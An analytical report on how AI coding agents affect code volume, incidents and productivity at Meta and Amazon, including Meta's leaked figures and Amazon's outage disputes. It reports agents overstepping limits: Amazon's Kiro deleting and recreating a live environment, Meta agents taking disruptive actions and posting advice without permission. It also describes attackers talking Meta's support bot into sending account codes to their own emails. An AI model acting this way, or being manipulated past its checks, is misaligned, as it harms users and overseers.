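# AI coding agents, incidents and developer productivity: what companies' internal reports and outside studies show

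## What counts as a change, an incident and a productivity gain

In 2026, internal documents at Meta reported that changes to the code of its internal platforms and infrastructure had grown 220% in a year, while changes that reached users as new or upgraded features had grown 36%. Major technical and security incidents rose 40%, and the time staff spent dealing with them rose 70%, according to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60% and replace the work*, a summary of a Reuters investigation.

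Meta was then trying to hand much of its staff's daily work, including programming, to AI. A coding assistant is an AI tool that suggests code or answers questions while a person does the editing. A coding agent takes a task, plans the work, edits the files and runs the commands itself, with a person supervising to some degree. Companies, tool vendors and academic researchers disagree about whether the amount of finished software rises as much as the amount of code if agents multiply the code, and about what happens to incidents. Much of their disagreement comes from counting different things under the same name.

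### The path of a code change

A code change is one or more edits to a shared codebase that a developer submits together with a short explanation. Users of GitHub, a site that hosts code, call it a pull request, and Meta's engineers call it a diff. It can contain one line or ten thousand. In an invented example, an online shop's checkout cancels a payment if the bank takes more than five seconds to answer, and customers have complained about failed orders. A developer decides to raise the limit to thirty seconds. She copies the shop's codebase, edits one line, tests it and submits the edit with an explanation.

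A second engineer reviews the change by reading the edits, asking for any corrections and then approving it. Meanwhile, automated tests run the program on inputs with known right answers and block the change if any answer is wrong. In the shop's tests, a stand-in for the bank replies instantly, so the thirty-second limit is never reached and every test passes. The change then joins the shared codebase (engineers say it "lands"), and a deployment installs the new version on the live servers.

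Careful operators install a new version on one server in a hundred first, then on the others if errors stay rare. This limits the blast radius, the number of users a faulty change reaches before someone notices. Engineers also keep the old version ready so that they can return to it, which they call a rollback. *Change Management*, a set of notes on Google's methods, attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes to a live system and recommends gradual rollout, quick detection and safe rollback. These changes include both code and configuration, the settings that a program reads when it runs.

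A coding assistant helps the developer write the code. It might propose the new line while she types, or explain what the old one did, but she still makes every edit, and her own pace limits how many changes she submits. A coding agent can do all the work from the customers' complaint to the submitted change. It searches the codebase for the limit, edits it, runs the tests, corrects what fails and writes the explanation, and the developer can have several agents working on other tasks at the same time. More of her job becomes checking the agents' work. "Our role is to direct, review and help them improve," Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, wrote of agents in a memo quoted by Business Today (2026). He expected that some tasks would soon need no human involvement.

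AI is used in the checking stages too. *Catching Bugs Before They Land* (Thummala, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta uses language models for "just-in-time" tests, which aim to catch bugs before a change lands. An agent with the right permissions can also bypass review and testing by running a command directly on a live server or database, which leaves no code change to count.

### Incidents and the people on call

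The shop's new limit goes live on a Tuesday and causes no problems until Friday evening, when the bank's system slows down. Thousands of payment requests now wait thirty seconds instead of five and use up all the checkout's connections, so the whole checkout stops. Monitoring software detects the drop in orders and sends an alert, or page, to the engineer on call, whose turn it is to respond at any hour.

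Google's *Being On-Call*, a chapter on how the company keeps services such as Search and Gmail running, gives typical response times of five minutes for systems that people use directly and thirty for less urgent ones. The first limit is so short because a service that must be available 99.99% of the time can be down for only about 13 minutes in a quarter. Whoever answers the page works out what is wrong, starts on a fix and escalates to other teams if the problem is too big for one person. Many teams keep a second engineer on call, and the software's developers usually take turns too.

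Somebody declares an incident in those first minutes, then opens a record, puts someone in charge and gives the failure a severity grade. The grade typically depends on how many users the failure affects, how badly it affects them, and whether money or private data is at stake. At Meta, a "Sev 1" is the second-highest grade, according to TechCrunch's *Meta is having trouble with rogue AI agents*. If private data is exposed to the wrong people for an afternoon, that is also an incident, even if every service ran normally.

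The shop's engineer rolls the change back, the checkout recovers, and the team writes a review, called a postmortem. According to O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE*, a postmortem should establish in detail what happened, find all the root causes, and assign work that will prevent a repeat or improve the response to it. Google's engineers do this without blaming individuals. The shop's reviewers would list the thirty-second limit, the unrealistic stand-in for the bank, a rollout that was never tested under heavy traffic, and the bank's slowness. If an agent had written the line, they might add that to the list, or might not think it worth recording. Because the review lists several causes, whether AI "caused" the outage would depend on which one a reader picked out.

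The number of incidents also depends on how a company defines one. Google defines an incident as a sequence of events and alerts that share a root cause and belong in the same postmortem, so a hundred alerts from one bad deployment count as a single incident. A company that groups its alerts differently will report a different total for the same events. If a company starts declaring incidents more readily, it will report an increase even if its systems are no less reliable.

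Google's engineers need six hours on average to deal with an incident, including the investigation, the repair, the postmortem and the resulting bug fixes, so Google sets a maximum of two incidents per 12-hour shift. The average comes from one company and probably predates coding agents, since the chapter that reports it reworks a 2015 article, Spadaccini and Guliani's *Being an On-Call Engineer*. Other companies' averages will differ, but firefighting, the time staff spend diagnosing and resolving incidents, displaces planned work everywhere, so more incidents mean less new software as well as less reliable software. To protect planned work, Google caps all operational work, including firefighting, at half of these engineers' time.

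### Five measures of delivery

Many companies track their software work with a set of measures from DORA, a research programme that Google took over in 2018. Harvey, in *DORA’s software delivery performance metrics*, defines five:

- **Lead time:** the time from a change's entry into version control (the stored history of the code) to its deployment on the live system.
- **Deployment frequency:** the number of deployments in a given period.
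- **Change failure rate:** the share of deployments that need immediate intervention, usually a rollback or a quick fix.
- **Recovery time:** the time it takes to recover from a failed deployment.
- **Rework rate:** the share of deployments that are unplanned and follow from an incident on the live system.

DORA groups lead time, deployment frequency and recovery time as "throughput", and change failure rate and rework rate as "instability". According to RedMonk's *DORA 2025* (2025), DORA's 2025 survey associated AI use with higher throughput and higher instability. Change failure rate and rework rate can differ because one failed deployment may need several repairs. RedMonk expects that unplanned deployments will typically outnumber outright failures.

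These measures have some gaps when applied to coding agents. Lead time is measured from when code enters version control, so it includes the wait for review but doesn't reflect the hours an agent saves on writing the code. A failed deployment counts once, whether it misspelled a label or stopped the checkout for a day. A command that an agent runs directly on a live database may not count at all, because it isn't a deployment.

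Since 2023, DORA's recovery time measure has covered only failures caused by a change to the live system. The earlier version also included failures with outside causes, such as a data centre outage, as Harvey (2026) explains in *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics*. A company's total incident count usually still includes both kinds, so part of any rise may be unrelated to code. Harvey also cautions against combining the five measures across teams or whole organisations, because a mobile app and a mainframe have little in common. The same objection applies to company-wide percentages like Meta's.

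### Activity, output and value

Productivity is output divided by input, mainly working hours. People who study coding tools disagree more about what should count as output than about the hours.

Activity, meaning lines of code, commits (the saved steps in a codebase's history) and code changes, is the easiest thing to count. Development tools record all of it automatically, and this telemetry costs almost nothing to collect. But activity is also the easiest thing to inflate, since an agent can write 500 lines where 50 would do, or split into ten changes what a person would have submitted as one. Harvey invokes Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people treat it as a target. In Harvey's example, managers order every application to deploy several times a day by the end of the year, and teams are tempted to manipulate the count.

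Delivered output is finished work that reaches users. If the shop adds a button that saves an item for later, the work might take forty code changes and count as one feature. Features have no standard size, so a company can raise its total by shipping smaller ones. The count also leaves out much useful work, such as raising the payment limit or moving the shop's database to cheaper servers. So when code grows much faster than features, some of the extra code may be waste and some may be groundwork for later improvements, but the two totals don't show how much of each there is.

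Value is what the work is worth to users or to the firm, such as more completed orders, lower running costs or returning customers. A button that nobody presses is delivered output without value. The payment limit might have had value if the bank's system had not failed on Friday. Companies ultimately pay developers for value, but it is the hardest of these to measure because sales respond to prices, advertising and the season as well as to software, often months later.

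A gain in one of these does not necessarily lead to a gain in the next. If a developer finishes a change in one hour instead of three, she saves two hours, but if the change then waits four days for a reviewer, customers still can't get it until the review is done. RedMonk argues more generally that individual productivity does not automatically improve the performance of the whole system. The time one programmer takes on one task and the number of features a company produces in a year can therefore both be measured accurately, even if one shows a gain and the other doesn't.

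### Counts and rates

An incident count is simply the number of incidents in a period. Incidents per change is that number divided by the number of code changes in the same period. The two can move in opposite directions, as they do in these invented figures for a team in the year before and the year after it adopts coding agents:

| | Year before | Year after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes | 1,000 | 3,000 | +200% |
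| Features delivered | 30 | 36 | +20% |
| Incidents | 10 | 15 | +50% |
| Incidents per 100 changes | 1.0 | 0.5 | −50% |
| Incidents per feature | 0.33 | 0.42 | +25% |

Both enthusiasts and critics of coding agents could quote this table honestly. Incidents per change fell by half, which is reassuring to anyone who feared that agents write more dangerous code than people do. But users experienced 15 incidents instead of 10, and at Google's figure of six hours per incident, staff spent 90 hours on them instead of 60. The number of incidents per feature also rose.

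The incident count is better than incidents per change for judging whether agents have been worthwhile, provided that incidents are graded by severity and reported alongside delivered output. Incidents per change can help show whether the typical change has become riskier, but it needs careful interpretation because it depends on the size of changes. Harvey advises teams to make each change as small as possible, since small changes are easier to understand and recover from. If a team follows this advice by splitting every change into three, its incidents per change will fall by two-thirds even if the same code fails just as often.

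## Meta's internal figures on code, features and incidents

Reuters published Meta's figures on 26 August 2026 in an investigation by Katie Paul, *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI*. Paul drew on scores of internal documents, posts and recordings, and on interviews with more than 20 people who knew the company, according to The Next Web. She wrote mainly about Meta's plan to hand much of its work to AI agents and shrink its teams, and she presented the internal data as a sign that the agents were falling short.

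Employees wrote these documents for colleagues, so they had less reason than the press office to make Meta's products look good. But the public sees only what employees chose to share and Paul chose to quote, and many employees were angry with the company by then. In Meta's staff survey for the half-year, favourable sentiment fell from 74% to 55%.

### Project OT

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and his senior managers drew up the plan in January 2026 at their annual retreat in Hawaii. They called it Project OT, for Organisation Transformation. AI would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and small groups of what one planning document called "talent-dense" staff would supervise it. In planning exercises, executives considered cutting many teams by as much as 60%, two people familiar with the project told Reuters. Some of those employees would move to new units,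 and others would lose their jobs in two rounds, in May and November. One human-resources executive expected the cuts to match or exceed those of three years earlier, when Meta cut about a quarter of its staff.

The idea grew out of an attempt to develop products faster. *Meta用一整年证明Agent无法取代员工* (Tina, 2026), a Chinese account of the investigation, reports that in 2025 a Meta product executive, Ime Archibong, set up five teams, each with two or three engineers and a designer. The teams used AI tools to build prototypes in four-week sprints instead of following six-month plans. Archibong hoped to explore more ideas at lower cost. Prototypes have few users and nobody on call for them, so Meta could learn little from such a trial about how incidents would change if the same methods spread to its live systems.

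An internal guide called the AI-Native Playbook described product teams of 10 to 20 specialists shrinking to "pods" of three to five, in which engineers, designers and product managers would all have the title "builder". At least 11 units had adopted pods by June.

### From the first warnings to Zuckerberg's concession

In March, the infrastructure teams that maintain the shared systems behind Meta's products reported "reliability warning signs". *220 Prozent mehr Code, 36 Prozent mehr Features* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German analysis of the investigation, links those signs to the growing volume of AI-generated code. According to an internal post in April, unchecked agents were performing "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute". This concern was about what agents did with their access to Meta's systems, rather than the quality of their code.

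On the night of 19 May, Zuckerberg called off planning for the November cuts. Meta went ahead with the May cuts the next morning. It laid off about 8,000 people, roughly 10% of its staff, and moved another 7,000 into AI-related work. Zuckerberg told employees in a memo that day that he expected no more company-wide layoffs in 2026 (Paul, 2026, *Meta CEO tells employees he does not expect more company-wide layoffs*).

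Reuters could not establish what changed his mind. Cornelißen argues that Meta spotted the problem in its own data and corrected course. That is possible, since the data already suggested by May that agents were not delivering the hoped-for gains. But employees were also in open revolt, and some investors were asking what Meta had gained from its spending on AI. The best-known comparison, between growth in code and growth in features, comes from a post that Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, wrote in early June, about two weeks after the decision.

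Zuckerberg addressed the disappointment at a staff meeting that Reuters reported on 2 July. Marneedi (2026) quotes the report in *Zuckerberg ‘Admits’ Meta’s Layoffs Were Ineffective*. Zuckerberg said the development of agents over at least four months "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected", and Meta's bets on its new structure had not yet paid off. He recalled that executives had been "super optimistic" at the start of the year about tools such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to The Next Web, he still expected benefits within three to six months. He did not mention incidents in the quoted remarks.

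### The four figures

| Measure | Change on a year earlier | Where the figure appeared | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure | +220% | Bosworth's post, early June 2026 | Year on year, exact dates unknown |
| Changes that reached users as new or upgraded features | +36% | Bosworth's post, early June 2026 | Year on year, exact dates unknown |
| Major technical and security incidents | +40% | Other internal posts, dates unknown | Year on year, exact dates unknown |
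| Staff time spent resolving those incidents | Up to +70% | Other internal posts, dates unknown | Year on year, exact dates unknown |

Bosworth is a strong advocate of agents and had no obvious reason to make them look bad, which makes the figures for code and features somewhat more credible. Nobody has publicly said who wrote the posts with the incident figures.

Bosworth may have used "year on year" to compare a recent month with the same month of 2025, or twelve months with the twelve before. If agents spread through Meta quickly in early 2026, comparing single months would show a much larger increase than comparing whole years, because the latest year would include months when fewer people used agents. If Bosworth's code figure is based on single months and the incident figure on whole years, the two describe different stages of the same change.

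Accounts of the Reuters investigation also differ on what rose 36%. TechSpot says it was the number of new or upgraded features, while The Next Web, Tina and Cornelißen refer to changes that reached users as features. The shop in the earlier example needed forty code changes for one save-for-later button. If its developers had used agents and split the same work into sixty smaller changes, the number of changes reaching users would have risen 50%, but users would still have received only one button. So if Bosworth counted changes, the number of features may have grown by less than 36%, or by more if changes became larger.

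Tina says resolution time rose by "as much as" 70%, while The Next Web and Cornelißen say it rose by 70%. Tina's figure might describe only the worst-affected teams, in which case the company-wide increase would be smaller. Tina also writes that the agents' disruptive actions *led to* the 40% rise in incidents, but the figures themselves don't support that causal claim. The Next Web and Cornelißen report the April post and the incident figure one after the other, without saying that one explains the other.

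### What follows if the figures cover the same systems

If we assume that all four figures describe the same systems over the same period, we can convert each to a multiple of the previous year's level (3.20 for a 220% rise, 1.40 for a 40% rise) and divide one multiple by another.

| Ratio | Calculation | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents per code change | 1.40 ÷ 3.20 = 0.44 | −56% |
| Incidents per delivered feature | 1.40 ÷ 1.36 = 1.03 | +3% |
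| Time per incident | 1.70 ÷ 1.40 = 1.21 | At most +21% |
| Code changes per delivered feature | 3.20 ÷ 1.36 = 2.35 | +135% |
| Resolution time per delivered feature | 1.70 ÷ 1.36 = 1.25 | At most +25% |

On this assumption, the average code change became less than half as likely to be followed by a major incident. This suggests that agents are not adding a lot of dangerous code to Meta's systems, but the likelihood would fall just as much if agents submitted smaller changes of the same quality.

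The 3% rise in incidents per feature is too small to interpret. If "40%" was rounded from a figure between 35% and 45%, the true change is between a 1% fall and a 7% rise. Meta's users would have received 36% more features and had 40% more major incidents, so the number of incidents per feature would have stayed about the same. A user who cares mainly about the service staying up would still be worse off, because there were more failures in total.

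The larger number of incidents explains only part of the 70% increase in resolution time. Time per incident also rose, by up to 21%, so the typical incident took more work to resolve. Perhaps the incidents were more serious, or each involved more people. Engineers may also need longer to find a fault in code that neither they nor their colleagues wrote.

How much working time Meta lost depends on the share that firefighting took up before, and that figure is missing. If it was 5%, a 70% rise would bring it to 8.5%, which most teams could absorb. If it was 20%, the same rise would bring it to 34% and cut the time left for planned work by more than a sixth.

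### Why the figures may not cover the same systems

Bosworth's 220% figure covers internal platforms and infrastructure, which Tina describes as software that Meta's employees use every day. His 36% figure covers what reached users of products such as Facebook and Instagram. The two figures may cover largely separate code, with separate teams. For example, an engineer who rewrites an internal tool for storing data adds to the count of platform changes without adding a feature for users outside Meta.

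The two figures may describe different code, but most commentary assumes that they measure the same code, first as it is written and then as it reaches users. Tina concludes that most of the agents' code was noise. Cornelißen writes that output more than tripled, that about a third more reached users, and that the rest got stuck in between. Neither conclusion follows if the figures describe different code. Platform work could have tripled for good reasons, such as long-postponed maintenance that agents made easier, while work on user features grew 36% independently. Some of the platform work may also be groundwork for features that users have yet to receive.

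The mismatch affects the incident ratios even more, since major incidents could come from anywhere in the company. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Meta had 100 major incidents in the earlier year and 140 in the later one, and that all 40 extra incidents began in the internal platforms:

- If the platforms accounted for 50 of the original 100, their incidents rose from 50 to 90, and incidents per platform change fell 44%.
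- If they accounted for only 10, their incidents rose from 10 to 50, and incidents per platform change *rose* 56%.

The break-even point is about 18 of the original 100. If the share is lower than that, the same calculation would show that code changes became riskier, not safer. Meta presumably knows the share but has not made it public, so the 56% fall in incidents per change depends on an assumption about it.

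The incident total may also include the disruptive actions described in the April post. If agents took those actions by running commands directly on live systems, the count of changes would not include them.

### What the documents leave out

The reported figures do not include a definition of a "major" incident. The total might cover only Meta's top two severity grades or several more. Staff may also have begun to grade incidents more strictly in the spring, after the warnings from infrastructure teams.

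Meta's figures also lack baselines. They don't include the number of incidents, so a 40% increase could mean 14 instead of 10, which might be chance, or 1,400 instead of 1,000, which almost certainly would not be. Growth rates for earlier years are missing too. If major incidents had already been rising by 40% a year before Meta's staff had agents, the latest rise would be no evidence against agents. The missing rates also weaken the evidence for agents. Bosworth's 36% for features is small next to the 220% for code, but it would be impressive if feature output had previously been flat, and ordinary if it had already been growing that fast.

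The most important missing number is the share of incidents that investigators traced to agents. One case shows how hard that tracing can be. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, an engineer posted a question for colleagues, and one of them had an AI agent analyse it. The agent posted an answer without permission. When an employee followed the advice, engineers without authorisation gained access to large amounts of company data for more than two hours. Meta graded the incident Sev 1, its second-highest grade, and told The Guardian that "no user data was mishandled". A strict tally of failures caused by agents might exclude this case because a person carried out the damaging step, though a looser tally would include it.

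The figures also lack a comparison group. Meta could have compared teams that used agents heavily with similar teams that used them little, or the same teams before and after they adopted agents. A company-wide total combines all teams and reflects everything else that happened in the year, including the layoffs and the transfer of engineers to AI training work. Orosz, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, estimates that 20–30% of Meta's engineers were transferred.

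The unknown dates of the incident posts also matter, because the layoffs of 20 May might explain part of the rise in incidents if the count ran into the summer, but cannot if it only ran up to April. The layoffs also do not mark the start of the upheaval among Meta's engineers, which *Why is Meta destroying its engineering organization?* (Orosz, 2026) traces back to around April.

### Meta's reply

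Meta confirmed that Project OT existed and that it had planned two rounds of cuts. It described the project as a year-long effort to reduce costs, redesign teams and move staff into priority work, such as producing AI training data. The company said the 60% figure was real but applied to scenarios for certain teams. Several large units were outside the exercise, and Meta never intended to cut 60% of its whole workforce. Leaders cancelled the November round before working out how many people would lose their jobs. "Ultimately, we didn't move forward with every scenario from the exercise," Meta said, adding that nobody had assumed it would.

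Cornelißen reports that Meta declined to comment on the data about disruptions linked to AI, while The Next Web says it declined to comment on the internal data in general. So Meta disputes how people have read its staffing plans, but it has neither confirmed nor contested the 40% and 70% figures in public. Its refusal is not an admission, since companies often decline to discuss leaked documents whether or not they are accurate. But the figures still lack the definitions and baselines that only Meta could supply.

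Meta's engineers have been more open about the general problem. In June 2026, on the website of an engineering conference, Meta (2026) listed making its infrastructure "safe by default for both agents and humans" as a core value. The engineers said that many of the tools they use to restore stability, such as emergency fixes and rerouting traffic, can also cause instability, and asked how AI could carry out such operations safely at Meta's scale. The April post had described much the same danger, that of an agent with powerful tools and nobody checking its actions. The "just-in-time" tests that Thummala and colleagues described in October address a different danger. They run before a change lands, so they cannot stop an agent from issuing a harmful command to a live server.

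### The takeover of Instagram accounts

Many reports on Project OT also mention a security breach from early June 2026, when hackers used Meta's new AI customer support bot to take over prominent Instagram accounts, including the dormant page of the Obama White House. Tina reports that once Meta's system had accepted that a request came from a plausible region, the attackers told the bot that someone had stolen the account and asked it to send a verification code to an email address they controlled. This defeated the purpose of the code, which is to confirm that the person asking can read the owner's email. According to Orosz, anyone could take over any account by asking the bot to replace the email address on file.

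Cornelißen treats the breach as the point when the problem behind the internal warnings became public. But the support bot handled customers' accounts and was not a coding agent. The attackers succeeded because Meta had let it act on requests without verifying who made them. A bot with the same permissions would have been just as easy to exploit if people had written all its code. The breach is therefore weak evidence about the safety of code that agents write, though it is good evidence that Meta gave an AI system too much authority with too few checks.

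Meta's total covers security incidents as well as technical ones, so the takeover is probably part of the 40% if the count ran into June. Under a rule like Google's, which groups events by root cause, it would count as one incident, however many accounts the hackers reached.

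## Amazon's outages and the dispute over whether AI caused them

Meta has not published the share of its incidents that investigators traced to agents. Amazon and the press have publicly disputed whether AI caused specific incidents at the company. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that a coding agent had brought down part of Amazon's cloud business. In March it reported that AI-assisted changes had contributed to a series of failures on Amazon's shopping site. Amazon responded to both stories in posts on its corporate website. *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026) dates the posts to 20 February and 11 March.

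The two sides disagree mainly about which facts would justify attributing a failure to AI, and they agree on more of the facts themselves than their language suggests.

### The Cost Explorer disruption of December 2025

In mid-December 2025, a tool that shows customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, what they are spending stopped working in mainland China. According to the technology news site GeekWire, four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to the tool, called Cost Explorer. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

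An environment is the set of servers, settings and permissions on which a service runs. Quinn, who advises companies on their AWS bills, says the operation was a teardown and replacement through CloudFormation, an AWS tool that builds environments from templates. Rebuilding from scratch is often a sensible way to repair a test system, since no customer depends on it, but customers of a live system lose the service until the rebuild finishes.

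Landymore reports in *Amazon’s Blundering AI Caused Multiple AWS Outages* that, according to employees who spoke to the newspaper, Amazon's engineers treated an AI tool as an extension of the person operating it and gave it the same permissions. The employees also said the engineers made the changes without the usual approval from a second person. One senior AWS employee called this outage and an earlier one "small but entirely foreseeable".

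Amazon accepts that the disruption happened but blames "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls". It says the failure affected one service in one of its 39 geographic regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes an Amazon statement saying that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", which made this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". In its post, Amazon calls the interruption "brief" without giving a duration, and it does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment.

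Quinn disputes the "one of 39" description. AWS runs its mainland China regions as a separate partition, and Quinn says the whole partition lost Cost Explorer. An AWS spokesperson told TechRadar (*Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*) that the disruption affected one of the two regions there. Both accounts could be right if Cost Explorer runs in one region but serves customers in both. Either way, the outage was small by Amazon's standards.

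Amazon mainly argues that a misconfigured role (in AWS, a named set of permissions that a person or program takes on) could have caused the same trouble with any developer tool, or with a person typing commands. That is true, but whether agents make such failures more frequent depends on how often a person with the same permissions would have deleted a live service to repair it. Meta's staff had complained in April that agents took disruptive actions that people were unlikely to take. If agents do choose such actions more often, excess permissions are more dangerous when an agent holds them. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, according to Landymore, but it did not publish a comparison.

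It also matters whether anybody approved the deletion. The AWS spokesperson told TechRadar that Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts by default, and that users choose which actions it can take. "User error" is a fair description if the engineer saw the plan and accepted it. If the engineer had switched off the authorisation requests, a person made the deletion possible but nobody decided on it. The senior employee said engineers had let the agent work "without intervention", which suggests that nobody checked the plan. Amazon has not said whether anyone approved it.

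Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems only after the incidents, as The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* points out. Second approvals may therefore have been customary before December without any system enforcing them. Quinn doubts that the remedy will work well, because it needs reviewers and Amazon has been laying off thousands of people.

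The accounts conflict most sharply over the earlier outage. The Financial Times reported at least two AWS outages involving AI tools, and The Decoder names the tool in the earlier one as Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant. Amazon disputes that this event affected AWS, but not that it happened. It called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon, and the company had told the Financial Times that user error was the cause "in both instances".

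The AI Incident Database lists the Cost Explorer case as *Incident 1442* and includes Amazon's objection. The entry does not independently confirm what Kiro did, since those details come from the newspaper's four sources.

### The retail outages of March 2026

Four high-severity incidents hit Amazon's shopping site in one week in early March, according to the Financial Times. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that Amazon's managers were worried by a string of "Sev 1s". Sev 1 is the highest severity level at Amazon, though only the second highest at Meta.

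Details of two of the four incidents have become public, mostly through internal documents that Business Insider obtained and NDTV summarised. On 2 March, Amazon's site showed customers wrong delivery times at checkout. The fault led to about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. The documents listed Amazon's AI tool Q as one of the triggers.

The second was much larger. On the afternoon of 5 March, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts. Reports on Downdetector, a website where users log outages, peaked at about 22,000 and fell below 650 only after about six hours, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Amazon blamed "a software code deployment". According to the internal documents, Amazon lost 6.3 million orders because of a change that someone had deployed without going through the formal documentation and approval process.

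By these figures, Amazon lost about 52 times as many orders in the 5 March outage as in the one on 2 March. The 2 March outage, which had a reported link to AI, accounts for roughly 2% of the orders lost in the two together. Nobody has published order losses for the other two incidents, but counting all four equally would give a poor idea of how much harm AI tools did.

Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of Amazon's e-commerce systems, devoted part of a regular weekly meeting on 10 March to the failures. He told staff in an email that the site's availability "has not been good recently". The Financial Times also obtained a briefing note for the meeting. According to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026), the note described a "trend of incidents" over several months with a "high blast radius" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as one of the factors. The Decoder's *Amazon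 makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* adds that the note listed "novel GenAI usage", for which Amazon had not yet fully established safeguards, among the causes. The trend went back to the third quarter of 2025.

Somebody deleted the reference to generative AI before the meeting. Roytburg credits this discovery to the Financial Times, which had seen both versions of the document, while Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, credits it to CNBC. Managers may have removed the line because it embarrassed a company that sells AI tools, or because they checked the incidents and found too little evidence for it. The deletion alone doesn't show which. The original line does show that at least one person who helped prepare the note thought AI-assisted changes were contributing to the trend.

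### Amazon's correction

In its second post, Amazon says the meeting reviewed several unrelated outages from one week, only one of which involved an AI tool. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool "inferred from an outdated internal wiki", and Amazon's systems then let the error spread further than they should have. According to the post, none of the incidents involved AI-written code, none affected AWS, and Amazon had not introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

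Amazon has not said which incident this was. It was probably the one on 2 March, because that is the only one whose reported causes include an AI tool.

Much of this correction is compatible with the briefing note. Amazon's count of one incident covers a single week, whereas the note described a trend that had lasted about two quarters. AI tools could have contributed to many incidents in the autumn and winter and to only one in early March. Amazon also denies that AI wrote the code, but the note made a weaker claim. If an engineer asks an assistant how a system works and then writes the change by hand, the change is "AI-assisted" but the code is not "AI-written". Amazon does not mention the note or the deleted line in the post.

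The dispute about approvals may also be about wording. The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, and The Decoder repeated this as fact. Amazon denies it. The documents Business Insider saw describe a different rule, a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 "Tier-1" systems, whose failure directly affects shoppers. Two people must review each change, and engineers must document it in an internal tool and pass automated reliability checks. Treadwell called this "controlled friction".

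If the reset applies to every change to those systems, whether a person or an AI wrote it, then Amazon both tightened its approvals and truthfully denied making a rule aimed at AI users. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports the reset alongside Amazon's denials in much this way. A general rule also fits the outage of 5 March, which reportedly began with a skipped approval and has no reported connection to AI.

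Amazon says the Financial Times "corrected some of its initial assertions", but does not say which. The corrections may have concerned the approval rule, the number of incidents involving AI, or something less important. Roytburg and Nolan both wrote after Amazon's post, and neither mentions a correction. Both still reported that the original briefing note had named AI-assisted changes as a factor, which suggests that the newspaper did not correct that claim.

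### Four tests of AI involvement

Amazon and its critics use at least four tests for whether a failure involved AI, and they often switch between them without saying so.

In its March post, Amazon relies on the *authorship* test, which a failure passes if AI wrote the code that failed. The test is narrow because it excludes failures caused by an AI's bad advice or by commands an agent runs on a live system. Amazon also does not define "AI-written", so it is unclear how it would classify a function that an assistant suggested and an engineer then edited.

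An incident meets the *advice* test if a person acted on something an AI tool told them. The incident with the outdated wiki meets it, as does the Sev 1 data exposure at Meta, in which an employee followed an agent's instructions. To meet the *action* test, the AI tool itself must have made the damaging change, as Kiro did in December. The *root cause* test is the most demanding, since an investigator has to decide that the AI tool was fundamentally at fault, rather than the permissions, documentation or supervision.

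The table shows how the tests apply to all six incidents. The March entries are based on Amazon's statements and on the assumption that Amazon and the Financial Times were counting the same four incidents.

| Incident | AI wrote the code | AI advised a person | AI carried out the action | AI was the root cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost Explorer, December 2025 | Not reported | No | Yes | Disputed |
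| Earlier event, outside AWS according to Amazon | Not reported | Not reported | Yes, according to an AWS employee | Disputed |
| Outdated wiki, March 2026 (probably 2 March) | No | Yes | No | Disputed |
| Checkout outage, 5 March 2026 | No | No | No | No |
| Two other incidents, March 2026 | No | No | No | No |
| **Number that pass** | **None known** | **1** | **2** | **0 to 3** |

Amazon can therefore say that AI caused none of the six, and a critic can say that AI was involved in half of them, and both would be factually correct. Landymore goes further and asserts, without citing a source, that AI "was used to produce the code" in the AWS outages. An agent's involvement in an outage doesn't establish this, because an agent can delete an environment without writing any of the code that runs in it.

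The root cause column depends most on judgement, as the wiki incident shows. Someone let a wiki page go out of date, an AI tool drew a wrong conclusion from it, an engineer acted on that conclusion, and Amazon's systems allowed the mistake to spread. A change in any one of these would probably have made the outage smaller or prevented it. Amazon names the engineer's error and the weak containment as the causes. This is a reasonable choice for preventing a repeat, because better containment protects the site against mistakes from any source.

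It is less useful for deciding whether AI tools add to the number of incidents, because investigators would need to judge what the engineer would have done without the tool. She might have read the same wiki page and made the same mistake. But if she would have noticed the date on the page, or asked a colleague who knew that the system had changed, the tool did make the difference. Quinn finds Amazon's explanation unconvincing as a defence because it still describes an engineer breaking the live site by following an AI tool's bad advice.

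None of the four tests would detect an indirect effect of AI use, even a large one. NDTV reports that AI has allowed Amazon's engineers to ship more code, which has strained the company's review process. An anonymous Amazon engineer told Nolan that colleagues rely on AI so heavily that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". If such habits led to the skipped approval on 5 March, AI use contributed to the week's most costly known outage, even though no AI tool wrote the code, gave the advice or made the change. No reported document links the skipped approval to these habits.

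### What neither side has published

Amazon has a commercial reason to dispute the link, since it sells Kiro to AWS customers. Quinn cannot recall AWS ever before publicly demanding that a newspaper correct its coverage of a routine disruption. The employees who spoke to the Financial Times may have had motives too. Roytburg reports that Amazon cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January. Its chief executive had told staff that the company would need fewer employees because of efficiency gains from AI. Documents would be better evidence than further statements from either side.

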